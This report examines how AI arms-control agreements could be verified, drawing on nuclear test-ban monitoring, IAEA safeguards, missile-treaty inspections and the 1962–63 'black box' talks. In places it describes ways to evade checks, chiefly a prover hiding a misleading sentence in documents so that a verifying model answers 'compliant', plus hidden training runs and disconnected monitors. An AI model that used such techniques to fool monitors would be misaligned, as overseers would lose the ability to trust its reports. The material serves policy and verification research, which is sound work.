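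Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory of earlier cases, the routes for data entering and leaving must be fixed and open to checking, and the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. They imagine an extreme version in which engineers build an open model directly into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, and run it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The chip could output only a number from 1 to 10. Today, developers would have to build the system on confidential computing, which has the weaknesses described above.

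Running a model once takes far less computation than proving mathematically what it did, but the guarantee is weaker. Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantee heuristic, because language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that the verdict is right. A Prover could also hide a sentence in its documents that misleads the model into answering "compliant". The one-word answer makes such mistakes hard to find. Both sides would want to know why the answer was "not compliant", but an explanation might reveal the secret the system was meant to protect.

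### Weaknesses found in cryptography in 2026

Commitments, attestations, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in a reasonable time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found flaws in some cryptographic methods used on the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods and are not new. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

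The statement does not name the affected methods or mention AI verification, so it does not show that any of the tools in this section are broken. But other states also cannot tell from it whether a proposed verification system uses one of those methods. For example, the proofs of Liang and colleagues are reliable only if the discrete logarithm problem, a classic problem behind internet security, is hard to solve. The statement leaves open whether that problem is affected. In an agreement between the United States and China, one government would know about the weaknesses and the other might not.

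There is some doubt about the post-quantum methods too. In a separate result published on 30 November, Anthropic found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of the NIST standards. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the company is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, but the approach does not break either standard in practice. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. That finding did not affect any system in use.

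An arms-control agreement would therefore need cryptography that the parties can replace. Replacing it is easy in software but difficult in chips. On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which attestations depend, because they may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency also told operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary. If a treaty relied on signing keys inside millions of AI chips and someone broke the signature method, the parties might have to replace the chips or fall back on other checks.

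Using several methods together helps only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheater with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, if the checks are independent. Two checks that use the same signature method are not independent. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrid schemes that combine several cryptographic systems, according to Free Press Journal. An attacker would then have to break all of them.

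The Prover can also protect old records by hashing its stored files again with a newer function and sending the Verifier the new Commitments, as long as it does so before anyone breaks the old function. Encrypted data is harder to protect, because an adversary can copy it today and decrypt it years later. A Prover that sends its model to a Neutral data centre over the internet takes that risk, so it may prefer to deliver the model by hand.

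## How have existing treaties divided the work between instruments and people?

Most tools for checking secret AI models are still prototypes, and no government has relied on them in a dispute. Nuclear agreements, however, have combined instruments and human inspectors for decades. This section describes how three of these systems divide the work.

| System | What or who detects | Who reviews | Who judges |
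|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | About 300 stations that record ground motion, sound and radioactivity | Analysts at an international data centre in Vienna | Each state for itself |
| Nuclear safeguards | Seals, cameras, radiation monitors and visiting inspectors | Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The IAEA and its board of member governments |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties | Satellites, radiation detectors and visiting inspectors | Each side's own experts | The other side's government |

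### Sorting earthquakes from nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

The monitoring network is running anyway. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations had passed certification, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation set up to carry out the treaty. Some stations can detect an explosion by recording ground shaking, sound in the oceans, or sound in the air that is too low-pitched for people to hear. The others collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

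The states that host the stations also own and operate them, under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023). Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in 2026 that Russia hosts 32 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. A state could therefore run some of the instruments that would detect its own tests. This is a limited weakness, because seismic waves cross borders and stations in other countries would record the same explosion.

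Data from a single station usually aren't enough to locate the source of a wave. Software in Vienna searches for detections at several stations that could share one source, and calculates the place, time and size of the event. It produces lists of events after one, four and six hours, as more data arrive. Analysts then review the third list, deleting false events, correcting real ones and searching for any the software missed. They aim to release the final bulletin within 10 days, but would have two days if the treaty were in force, according to Qorbani, Wang and colleagues in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*.

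The software often reports false events and misses real ones. Analysts reject about 43% of the events in the third list as false, according to Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues in *The Iterative Processing Framework*. Between January 2010 and November 2022, analysts also added 167,966 events the software had missed, or about 36 a day, as Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*. These made up 27% of all the events analysts kept, and most were small, with magnitudes around 3.5.

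Analysts correct many of the events they keep. Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, examined automatic detections from the main seismic arrays in 2023. Analysts had changed the wave-type label on about 33% of them and moved the arrival time by more than two seconds on about 26%.

Software that mislabels seismic waves can drop a real event from its lists. Wang and colleagues traced a magnitude 4.4 event off the coast of Chile that eight seismic stations had detected, but the software identified the wave type correctly at only one. Different types travel at different speeds, so a wrong label gives a wrong distance. The event was in the one-hour list but not in the two later lists, even though the software had more data by then. Analysts had to rebuild the event by hand.

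The standard software considers only the stations that detected something. Analysts also ask which other stations should have detected an event of the reported size, and treat missing detections as a sign that the event is false. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins* (2026) describes a program that does the same. In a year of one-hour lists, the program identified more than 72% of the false events and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones.

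*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events in its data. In a list of 1,000 events, 580 of them false, the program would flag about 418 false events and 21 real ones. Deleting every flagged event automatically would be hard to defend if one of the 21 might be a nuclear test. Cohen and colleagues see their method as a way to reduce analysts' workload, and they argue that software used to check compliance must explain its decisions in terms of the physics experts already use.

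In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved the program NET-VISA as the new starting point for analysts. NET-VISA searches for the set of events that would best explain all the detections, and it is trained on bulletins that analysts have already corrected. Its developers have extended this training to roughly five to ten years of data, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025).

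When NET-VISA ran beside the older program in 2018 and 2019, it listed about 86% of the events in the final bulletin, while the older program listed 70%. But about 53% of the events NET-VISA listed were not in the bulletin, only slightly better than the older program's 56%. Some of these were real events too small to qualify. NET-VISA therefore improves on the older program mainly by missing fewer events, and analysts still have many to reject.

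The analysts are already short of time. Qorbani and colleagues say the number of events has grown much faster than the number of analysts. At least 20% of the work exceeds the unit's capacity, and the unit often needs two outside helpers.

After the human review, another program screens out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect it to exclude 32% of the reviewed events. Another 35% are too small for the program to assess, and 19% lack enough data. The remaining 14% are events that the program could not exclude, not suspected nuclear tests. At the average rate since 1999, they would come to about 12 a day.

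Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, all parties have access to the same data, and each is responsible for its own final judgement about an event. Officials in Vienna do not decide whether a state has broken the treaty, though a state can have the data centre there automatically apply the state's own screening rules. If the treaty enters into force, a state could also request an on-site inspection, in which up to 40 people could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, initially for 60 days. Until then, inspectors can only hold exercises, such as the one in Namibia in 2026 that involved about 250 experts from more than 60 countries.

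### Keeping track of nuclear material between visits

The test-ban network looks for a sudden event. The IAEA has the slower job of checking that nuclear material in civilian use stays there. Each state declares how much it has and where, and inspectors check the accounts with a simple calculation:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 518, the two-kilogram gap may come from measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, which provides a common standard for judging how serious a discrepancy is.

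Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal containers that nobody needs to open and rely on the previous measurement if the seal is intact. Cameras record movements in places such as fuel stores. Radiation monitors can run unattended for months, and some equipment sends its data to the IAEA's headquarters. Software can pick out the images that show movement, but a person has to compare them with the operator's account of what happened.

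In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is an average of two or three per location, so most sites have no inspector present on most days. A visit alone would show only what was there that day, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A core group of about 275 inspectors regularly does the field work, according to an IAEA bulletin. In 2021 inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, or roughly 100 for each member of that group.

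In June 2022 Iran interrupted the monitoring record by removing cameras that covered its production of centrifuge parts, and the IAEA could not later reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. The agency's director general said in a statement of 10 September that attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 had led to a complete suspension of inspections (IAEA, 2025).

The IAEA insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It asked for new design information on the damaged sites. It also asked for a special report on the country's enriched uranium, because its old measurements could no longer show how much uranium was at each location. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not regained full access, according to a later IAEA statement (2025).

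A similar gap could do more harm under an AI agreement. Inspectors can still look for uranium and weigh it after a gap, but computing leaves nothing comparable behind. A very large site could complete a forbidden training run during a month without working sensors, and the finished model could fit on a single storage drive.

The IAEA can say that it is no longer able to draw a conclusion about a state, instead of calling it "compliant" or "in violation". It says this about some states with little nuclear material whose old agreements restrict what inspectors can do there. An AI Verifier could use the same category when it has lost access but has no evidence of cheating.

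Accurate accounting of declared material also does little to reveal secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the IAEA's earlier system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite regular inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. States that accept the newer rules declare more sites, and the political barrier to inspecting suspicious sites in those states is much lower. The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

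### Telling a banned missile from a legal one

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other's missiles without an international agency. Under some treaties they relied on satellites and presumably spies, as Baker describes. Under others they also declared the number, type and location of their weapons, and each side sent inspectors to check, mostly by simple measurement.

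The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which looked very similar. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, so the Americans needed to know which missile was leaving the plant.

American inspectors were based at the Votkinsk factory for 13 years to carry out portal monitoring, which means checking everything large enough to matter as it passes through a gate. Sensors helped them identify vehicles that could carry a missile, and they could measure the cargo, X-ray it and sometimes look inside. They did not need to enter the factory. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

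*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed a radiation detector that inspectors at missile bases used to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutrons around each missile was different. People chose which missile to test and made sure the test was fair, and the detector showed which type it was, the one thing they could not tell by eye.

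New START, which took effect in 2011, limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design. They then compared the count with the other side's declaration.

These visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two governments can still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but they can no longer check how many warheads are on a missile, which only inspectors could do.

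### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Baker argues that AI verification would face many of the same problems. It would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, withstand well-funded opponents and keep track of equipment that has both civilian and military uses. He then takes the likely objections to AI inspections and asks whether states have accepted something at least as difficult before:

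- Secrecy: states may not want to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
- Cost: Baker estimates that inspections would cost no more than, or about as much as, nuclear safeguards, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres.
- Lack of precedent: all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

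His optimism depends on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. It also depends on states setting up a limited system early, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly. He considers only AI training on large numbers of specialised chips. He thinks states may be less willing to pay for AI verification than they were for nuclear verification.

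Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A system that catches only half of all cheaters would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all of them if there were three attempts. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

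Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, are more doubtful. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and the two see no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. Researchers who study how models work internally can't yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change considerably while diplomats are still negotiating.

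These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Baker mainly discusses chips, while Fujimoto and Benz discuss what models might do. Inspectors can count chips, seal racks and measure electric power much as they count missiles and seal containers. But they have no instrument that measures whether a model is dangerous or how its owner intends to use it.

Nuclear treaties often avoid questions of purpose by regulating something measurable. An IAEA inspector can detect that eight kilograms of plutonium are missing without knowing why the government wants it. A limit on computing works the same way for AI, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

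The test ban's way of sharing evidence would also be difficult to copy. Seismic readings reveal few secrets, so every state can check the analysts' work. Detailed readings from an AI chip can leak data about the model it is running, so states might have to accept a verdict from an approved program or an Assessor without seeing the evidence. If a Prover disconnects a network tap, no station in a neighbouring country will pick up the signal, as a seismic station could after a nuclear test.

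Human review of automatic alarms is easier to transfer to AI agreements, and the analysts' corrections could improve the software, as they do with NET-VISA. But it works only if the analysts can keep up with the alarms. The test-ban software has produced about 145 events a day for the whole world, and its analysts already need help. Judging by the one chip tested so far, a current sensor on every chip at a large site would raise far more than 145 false alarms a day, so a single power meter for the whole site looks more practical.

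## Is an automated finding enough for governments?

Suppose a power meter shows that a site was training a large model when its owner had declared only chatbot traffic. This finding is about electricity use, so a government still has to decide whether the owner broke the treaty and whether any breach is serious enough to act on.

If a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations and the instruments record 1.02 × 10^26, the operator might explain that the extra 2% came from repeating work after some chips failed. Instruments can measure the total, and lawyers can settle in advance whether repeated work counts. But a president would still have to decide whether a 2% excess justifies an accusation that might end the agreement, which no measurement can settle.

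A preface published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also distinguishes the technical question of what a technique can detect from the political question of how much verification is enough. Officials argue about the political question within governments as well as between them.

Harack and colleagues illustrate the political question with a system that perfectly verifies 80% of a state's AI chips. They see no general answer to how much the other 20% should worry the Verifier. A lot depends on how many chips the state has. If it has a million, the 200,000 unverified chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If it has 10,000, the 2,000 unverified chips would need about four years.

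### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials have tried to define how much verification is enough. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, defended the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before the Senate. He called verification "adequate" if the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond. In 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, defined "effective" verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* describes the INF standard in much the same way, and adds that the ability to detect and respond also deters cheating.

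The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* calls the Reagan administration's standard stricter because it emphasised on-site inspection. But the two definitions are nearly identical, so the administrations differed mainly in what they demanded to meet them. Negotiators also adjusted the rules to fit the available evidence. The SALT treaties counted missile launchers, which satellites could see, because Moscow refused the inspections needed to count warheads.

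Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, had set a broader test in 1963, recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). He accepted that no system could be foolproof, so he required three things of an effective nuclear test ban:

- Verification had to deter the Soviet Union from cheating.
- Any cheating that escaped detection had to be too small to change the military balance substantially.
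- The United States had to be ready to resume testing if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty.

"Militarily significant" is harder to define for AI than for missiles. A state that secretly trains one forbidden model can copy it onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas a hidden missile adds only one missile to its arsenal. But a training run slightly above the limit may produce a model hardly better than a legal one. The parties would have to decide which capabilities could change the balance between them, such as finding flaws in military networks, and then estimate how large a breach would have to be to produce those capabilities.

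"In time to respond" can at least be expressed as a sum:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

A site with 100,000 fast chips could complete the forbidden run in 29 days. If the state needs another 60 days to put the model to military use, it benefits from the violation after 89 days. If a meter detects the run within a day and the other government takes 30 days to decide, that government has 58 days left to respond. A check of records every three months might not detect the run until the model was in use. If the response takes six months, even instant detection comes too late, and the other side has to prepare its response before any violation occurs. Rusk's third requirement therefore applies to AI too. A state that is ready to strengthen its defences or resume its own training quickly can tolerate slower or less certain detection.

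Harack and colleagues point out that the Verifier wants to check soon after the work is done, while the Prover may prefer to wait until its data are less sensitive. A one-year delay might protect a company's secrets well, but it would fail the 89-day test.

### The case for relying on machines

Inspectors could realistically examine only a small sample of the world's AI chips each year. An instrument can monitor its chips continuously, and installing more instruments doesn't require training more experts. Harack and colleagues add that states can make hardware checks more or less intensive depending on how much certainty they want, which is much harder with checks on people.

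Speed matters because a large training run may last only weeks. In the current-sensor experiment described earlier, the monitor typically detected hidden training within three seconds, far sooner than an inspector could have reached the site.

Machines are also consistent. A program applies the same threshold to rivals and friends, and it reports the same findings even when a summit is near. A government may hesitate to request a special inspection because the request usually signals suspicion, whereas automated checks cover every country all the time and so don't single anyone out.

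An instrument can also leak less information than a visiting expert would. Some governments may object to any foreign official on their territory, however little that official would learn, and may accept only an instrument.

### Objections, and the best replies to them

*Leaders have to explain an accusation.* If a president tells a legislature that a program returned "not compliant," legislators will ask how the program works, and so will allies asked to join in sanctions. It is best to prepare the explanation before any dispute. The parties could publish the program and its error rates, and let allied experts try it on sample cases. Legislators already rely on experts to interpret seismic data and could do the same here. This approach would work better for a chip count than for a test whose questions must stay secret.

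A one-bit "fail" does not show whether the Prover hid a training run or submitted the wrong file. The parties could instead use, for example, 20 narrow tests and report a pass or fail for each, which would reveal at most 20 bits. A government could then say that the Prover failed the test for swapping in a different model, but the results still wouldn't show whether the failure was deliberate.

An accused government can call the software biased or compromised, but it can say the same of an inspector. Several centres could also repeat an automated test on machines from different suppliers, which isn't possible with an inspector's judgement. Repeating the test is a weaker answer to doubts about the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues explain that, unless the two sides can check how advanced chips are made, they must either use simpler, slower ones or accept that the advanced chips may contain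 hidden functions. A Chinese government accused on the evidence of an American-designed chip could raise that doubt, and few outsiders could judge whether it was justified.

Governments need someone to hold responsible if a false alarm destroys a treaty, and they can't question a program under oath or fire it. The agreement could make named officials responsible for approving the program and its thresholds, and require another official to review and sign every accusation. The reviewer needs the time and authority to disagree, since a person who signs hundreds of findings a week will probably approve them out of habit. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could also challenge automated results using context that a narrow test leaves out.

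These replies make automated evidence more usable, but most of them need people to explain, review or take responsibility for it. The test-ban talks of 1962–63 are a precedent, since one side proposed relying mainly on machines.

### The "black boxes" of 1962–63

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests. By 1962 they agreed that each could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspections on the others' territory. Underground tests were harder because they can resemble earthquakes. Experts had concluded in 1958 that a good network could identify at least 90% of five-kiloton disturbances, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, but smaller explosions were harder to identify.

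In September 1962 scientists at the Pugwash conference, an unofficial East–West meeting, discussed unstaffed automatic seismic stations, which people soon called "black boxes". Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, offered to accept two or three on Soviet territory, with others near the borders of the nuclear states. He described the idea as "mechanical control without men". He maintained that existing national equipment was sufficient, and said he was making the offer to remove American doubts.

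In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy welcomed the idea but said it would take many more stations. He also wanted a modest number of inspections, because the stations' data would still leave the cause of some tremors in doubt. The table shows how the two positions then changed, with all inspection numbers given per year.

| Date | Soviet position | American position |
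|---|---|---|
| September–October 1962 | 2–3 automatic stations, no inspections offered | Many more stations and some inspections |
| November 1962 | 2–3 automatic stations, 2–3 inspections by invitation | Nearer 10 staffed stations, 8–10 compulsory inspections |
| December 1962–January 1963 | 3 automatic stations, 2–3 inspections | Automatic stations in the main earthquake zones, 8–10 inspections |
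| February–April 1963 | 3 automatic stations, 3 inspections | 7 inspections, with stations nearly agreed |
| July 1963 | Automatic stations, no inspections | Inspections for any underground ban |

The November figures come from Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator. Soviet officials believed he had offered a number as low as two to four, but Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, insisted that he had said nearer eight to ten. The misunderstanding mattered because Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer in December, while Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had not matched an American concession.

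Part of the dispute was about evidence. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) objected that the three proposed automatic stations were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and he asked for stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent. The proposed stations would help detect tremors, but he doubted that they would help identify many more as natural. He also wanted American or international observers to visit periodically and place portable seismometers beside the automatic ones. The automatic stations, which were meant to replace inspectors, would therefore still have needed some human visitors to check them.

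Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the stations. In talks that month, the two sides exchanged station lists and measurements of background noise, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. This was the part of the dispute that technical work could narrow, and by April the Western leaders thought the remaining difference over stations was fairly small.

The number of inspections also had a technical basis. Dean had earlier proposed one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, which gave 12 for 60 tremors and 20 for 100. Better equipment and lower estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes then allowed Washington to reduce its demand. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the US disarmament agency, described a "peace game" to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. His staff took about 170 suspicious events from an average year and removed those that were probably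 natural, for example because they were too deep or under the sea. This left 30 to 40.

If 35 events remained and five were secret tests, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 38% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 70% chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, although they might visit the right place and find nothing. Dean argued that three inspections a year would in practice amount to only one, because Washington would never want to use its last inspection and would face a long argument over using the others.

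The conditions of an inspection also mattered. Rusk told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that even a hundred badly arranged inspections would provide no assurance. The United States wanted to settle how to choose tremors, how large an area to search and who would be on the team before fixing the number of inspections, but the Soviet Union wanted to fix the number first. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an impasse in their joint letter of April 1963, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). They suggested a quota covering several years, so that either side could use more inspections in a year with more suspicious tremors.

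Politics affected both positions. Kennedy implied that Congress was one reason for requiring inspections when he wrote that they were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within his administration over how many inspections were necessary, and concern throughout the talks about Senate approval. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, expected a tough fight in the Senate but thought a treaty could pass, according to the Evening Star's *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact* (1963).

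Khrushchev treated inspections as a political concession, since he claimed that they had no technical purpose. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet contact told the American editor Norman Cousins that Khrushchev needed results from his policy of seeking agreement with the West and was convinced that three inspections and three stations would satisfy Washington. A demand for seven inspections would then have looked like a second concession. Rusk recognised that the bargain was uneven, because Moscow could learn a great deal from America's open society and so had less need of inspections.

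Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 15 July 1963 but still accepted the black boxes. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, promised that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev also saw no need for scientists from the two sides to discuss their differences. By then, better seismic evidence could hardly have resolved the disagreement.

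The documents suggest that questions of evidence explain why Washington would not accept machines alone, but they explain less well the final gap between three and seven inspections. Rusk said that any tests the proposed system missed would not significantly alter the military balance, but he gave no calculation showing that seven inspections met this standard and three did not. The number depended on how much risk American leaders would accept and defend in the Senate, and on how many foreign visits Khrushchev would tolerate.

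In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty needed no inspections on anyone's territory. As with SALT, the negotiators had limited the ban to what they could already verify, and underground testing continued.

### When a government can't show its evidence

At the 1963 hearing, Rusk also said that American detection was better than he could explain in public. Senator Hubert Humphrey asked how the public could know about the system if officials made it "hush-hush" every time it came up. Rusk answered that disclosure could damage the system and embarrass countries that helped with detection but were not American allies.

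Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a problem with revealing intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A state may want to reveal intelligence that another state is breaking the rules, but disclosure could expose a spy, an intercepted line or a satellite's abilities. The violator could then cut off the source. Without disclosure, other governments have little reason to believe the accusation.

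Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can help if it can use secret information without spreading it widely. They find that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it. The drawbacks are that states with large intelligence services gain influence over what the organisation investigates, and the public sees less of the evidence.

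Treaty instruments partly solve this problem. Both sides already know where an agreed power meter is and what it records, so a government can cite its reading without exposing a spy. A government could use intelligence to decide where to look, then use the meter's readings as evidence for an accusation. But the Prover may have accepted the meter only on condition that its readings stay confidential. The treaty therefore has to specify which results a government may show to its legislature, its allies and the public.

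### Why states rarely agree to inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms limits, even though limits could often save rivals the expense of an arms race. Monitoring has to show the Verifier that the Prover is complying, without revealing information the Verifier could use to threaten the Prover. If the Verifier needs to see more than the Prover can safely show, no deal is possible, even if both sides would prefer limits to an arms race.

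In spring 1963, Washington asked for seven inspections and Moscow offered three, which fits this pattern. The theory explains less well why Khrushchev cut his offer from three to none within a few months, since it is not obvious that three visits had become more dangerous. His belief that he had already made his concession and his need to show results at home may explain it better.

The strongest argument for automation also comes from this theory. If a program can confirm compliance while revealing less than an inspector would, the Verifier can learn what it needs at less risk to the Prover, which makes some otherwise impossible deals possible. But the program's finding has to convince the Verifier. Khrushchev's black boxes reduced the exposure of Soviet territory, though they did not give Washington enough confidence about the cause of a tremor.

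In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study how two features of a technology affect arms-control agreements: how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, the Verifier has to examine them more closely, and if the technology is also widely integrated, close examination exposes many unrelated secrets. Arms control is therefore hardest when both conditions hold.

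Military and civilian uses of AI seem hard to tell apart, because the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot and a military planning system. Companies, hospitals and armies all use these chips. A rule about large training runs is easier to verify than a rule about "military AI" because it applies to relatively few sites and doesn't require the Verifier to identify each use.

### Which rules could rely on an automated result?

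An automated result is most useful when the parties have already agreed what would count as a breach. Baker gives two examples of possible AI rules. One would stop the training of a large model once it reached a certain score on an objective test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The other would require developers to train models for autonomous weapons with measures that reduce unintended behaviour. The table compares these with other possible rules.

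| Rule | What a program could establish | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 50,000 AI chips at a registered site | Whether the recorded chips exceed the limit | Whether an unexplained mismatch is serious |
| No training run above 10^26 operations | Whether the measured total exceeds the limit | Whether linked jobs count as one run |
| Stop training at a set cyberattack score | Whether the model reached the score | Whether the test still reflects the danger |
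| Train weapon models to reduce unintended behaviour | Whether training included the agreed measures | Whether they were enough for that weapon |
| No AI project intended to develop biological weapons | Whether the data contain listed material | What the project is for |
| A human must be involved in major military operations | Whether someone entered an approval | Whether that person had a real choice |

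People make most of the difficult judgements about a chip count while drafting the treaty, when they choose the limit, define an AI chip and decide how to treat broken ones. A program can then apply the rule with little room for argument, provided inspectors have confirmed that the count covers the whole site. A rule about purpose leaves most of the judgement until after the evidence arrives. For example, a program might find protein sequences in the training data, but a vaccine project could need them as well as a weapons project.

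Drafters can set numerical limits for some dangers, as in the cyberattack test. This makes the result easier to automate but shifts the disagreement to which test to use. A model might score just below the limit and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover, and the parties would have to update the test as models improve.

How much a government can leave to a machine also depends on what it would do with the result. It could accept thousands of automated passes without an official reviewing each one, as long as people regularly checked that the system still worked. A failed chip count could automatically trigger a recount, because an unnecessary recount would do little harm. But a public accusation or withdrawal from the treaty would need an official who could defend the decision and answer for it if the count was wrong, even for a rule as simple as a chip count.

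## What should happen when the evidence is ambiguous?

When a chip count doesn't match, the Verifier can recount, but many findings have no such obvious next step. A cracked seal or a re-run that gives slightly different numbers could result from a secret workload or an ordinary accident. Ignoring such findings would make cheating easy, but treating each one as a breach would soon destroy the agreement.

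### Innocent and guilty explanations

| Signal | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | A useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution gives a different result | Wrong software version, rare memory error, wrong file | Invented training record, or a different model answered | Repeat the segment on other machines, then test its neighbours |
| The site uses more power than its declared work explains | Slow code, extra cooling, badly calibrated meter | Undeclared workload | Install a second meter and time the declared code |
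| A seal is broken | Repair, rough handling, weak adhesive | Someone moved a cable or swapped a chip | Compare the camera footage with the repair log |
| An employee gives an unclear tip | Misunderstanding, grudge, hope of a reward | The employee has seen part of a violation | Ask for a detail that other evidence could confirm |

The Verifier can check some of the Prover's excuses against known failure rates. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found at most about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found at most about 30. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 such devices would have an error between once every two weeks and once every 14 months. A Prover that blamed memory errors for daily mismatches would not be believable.

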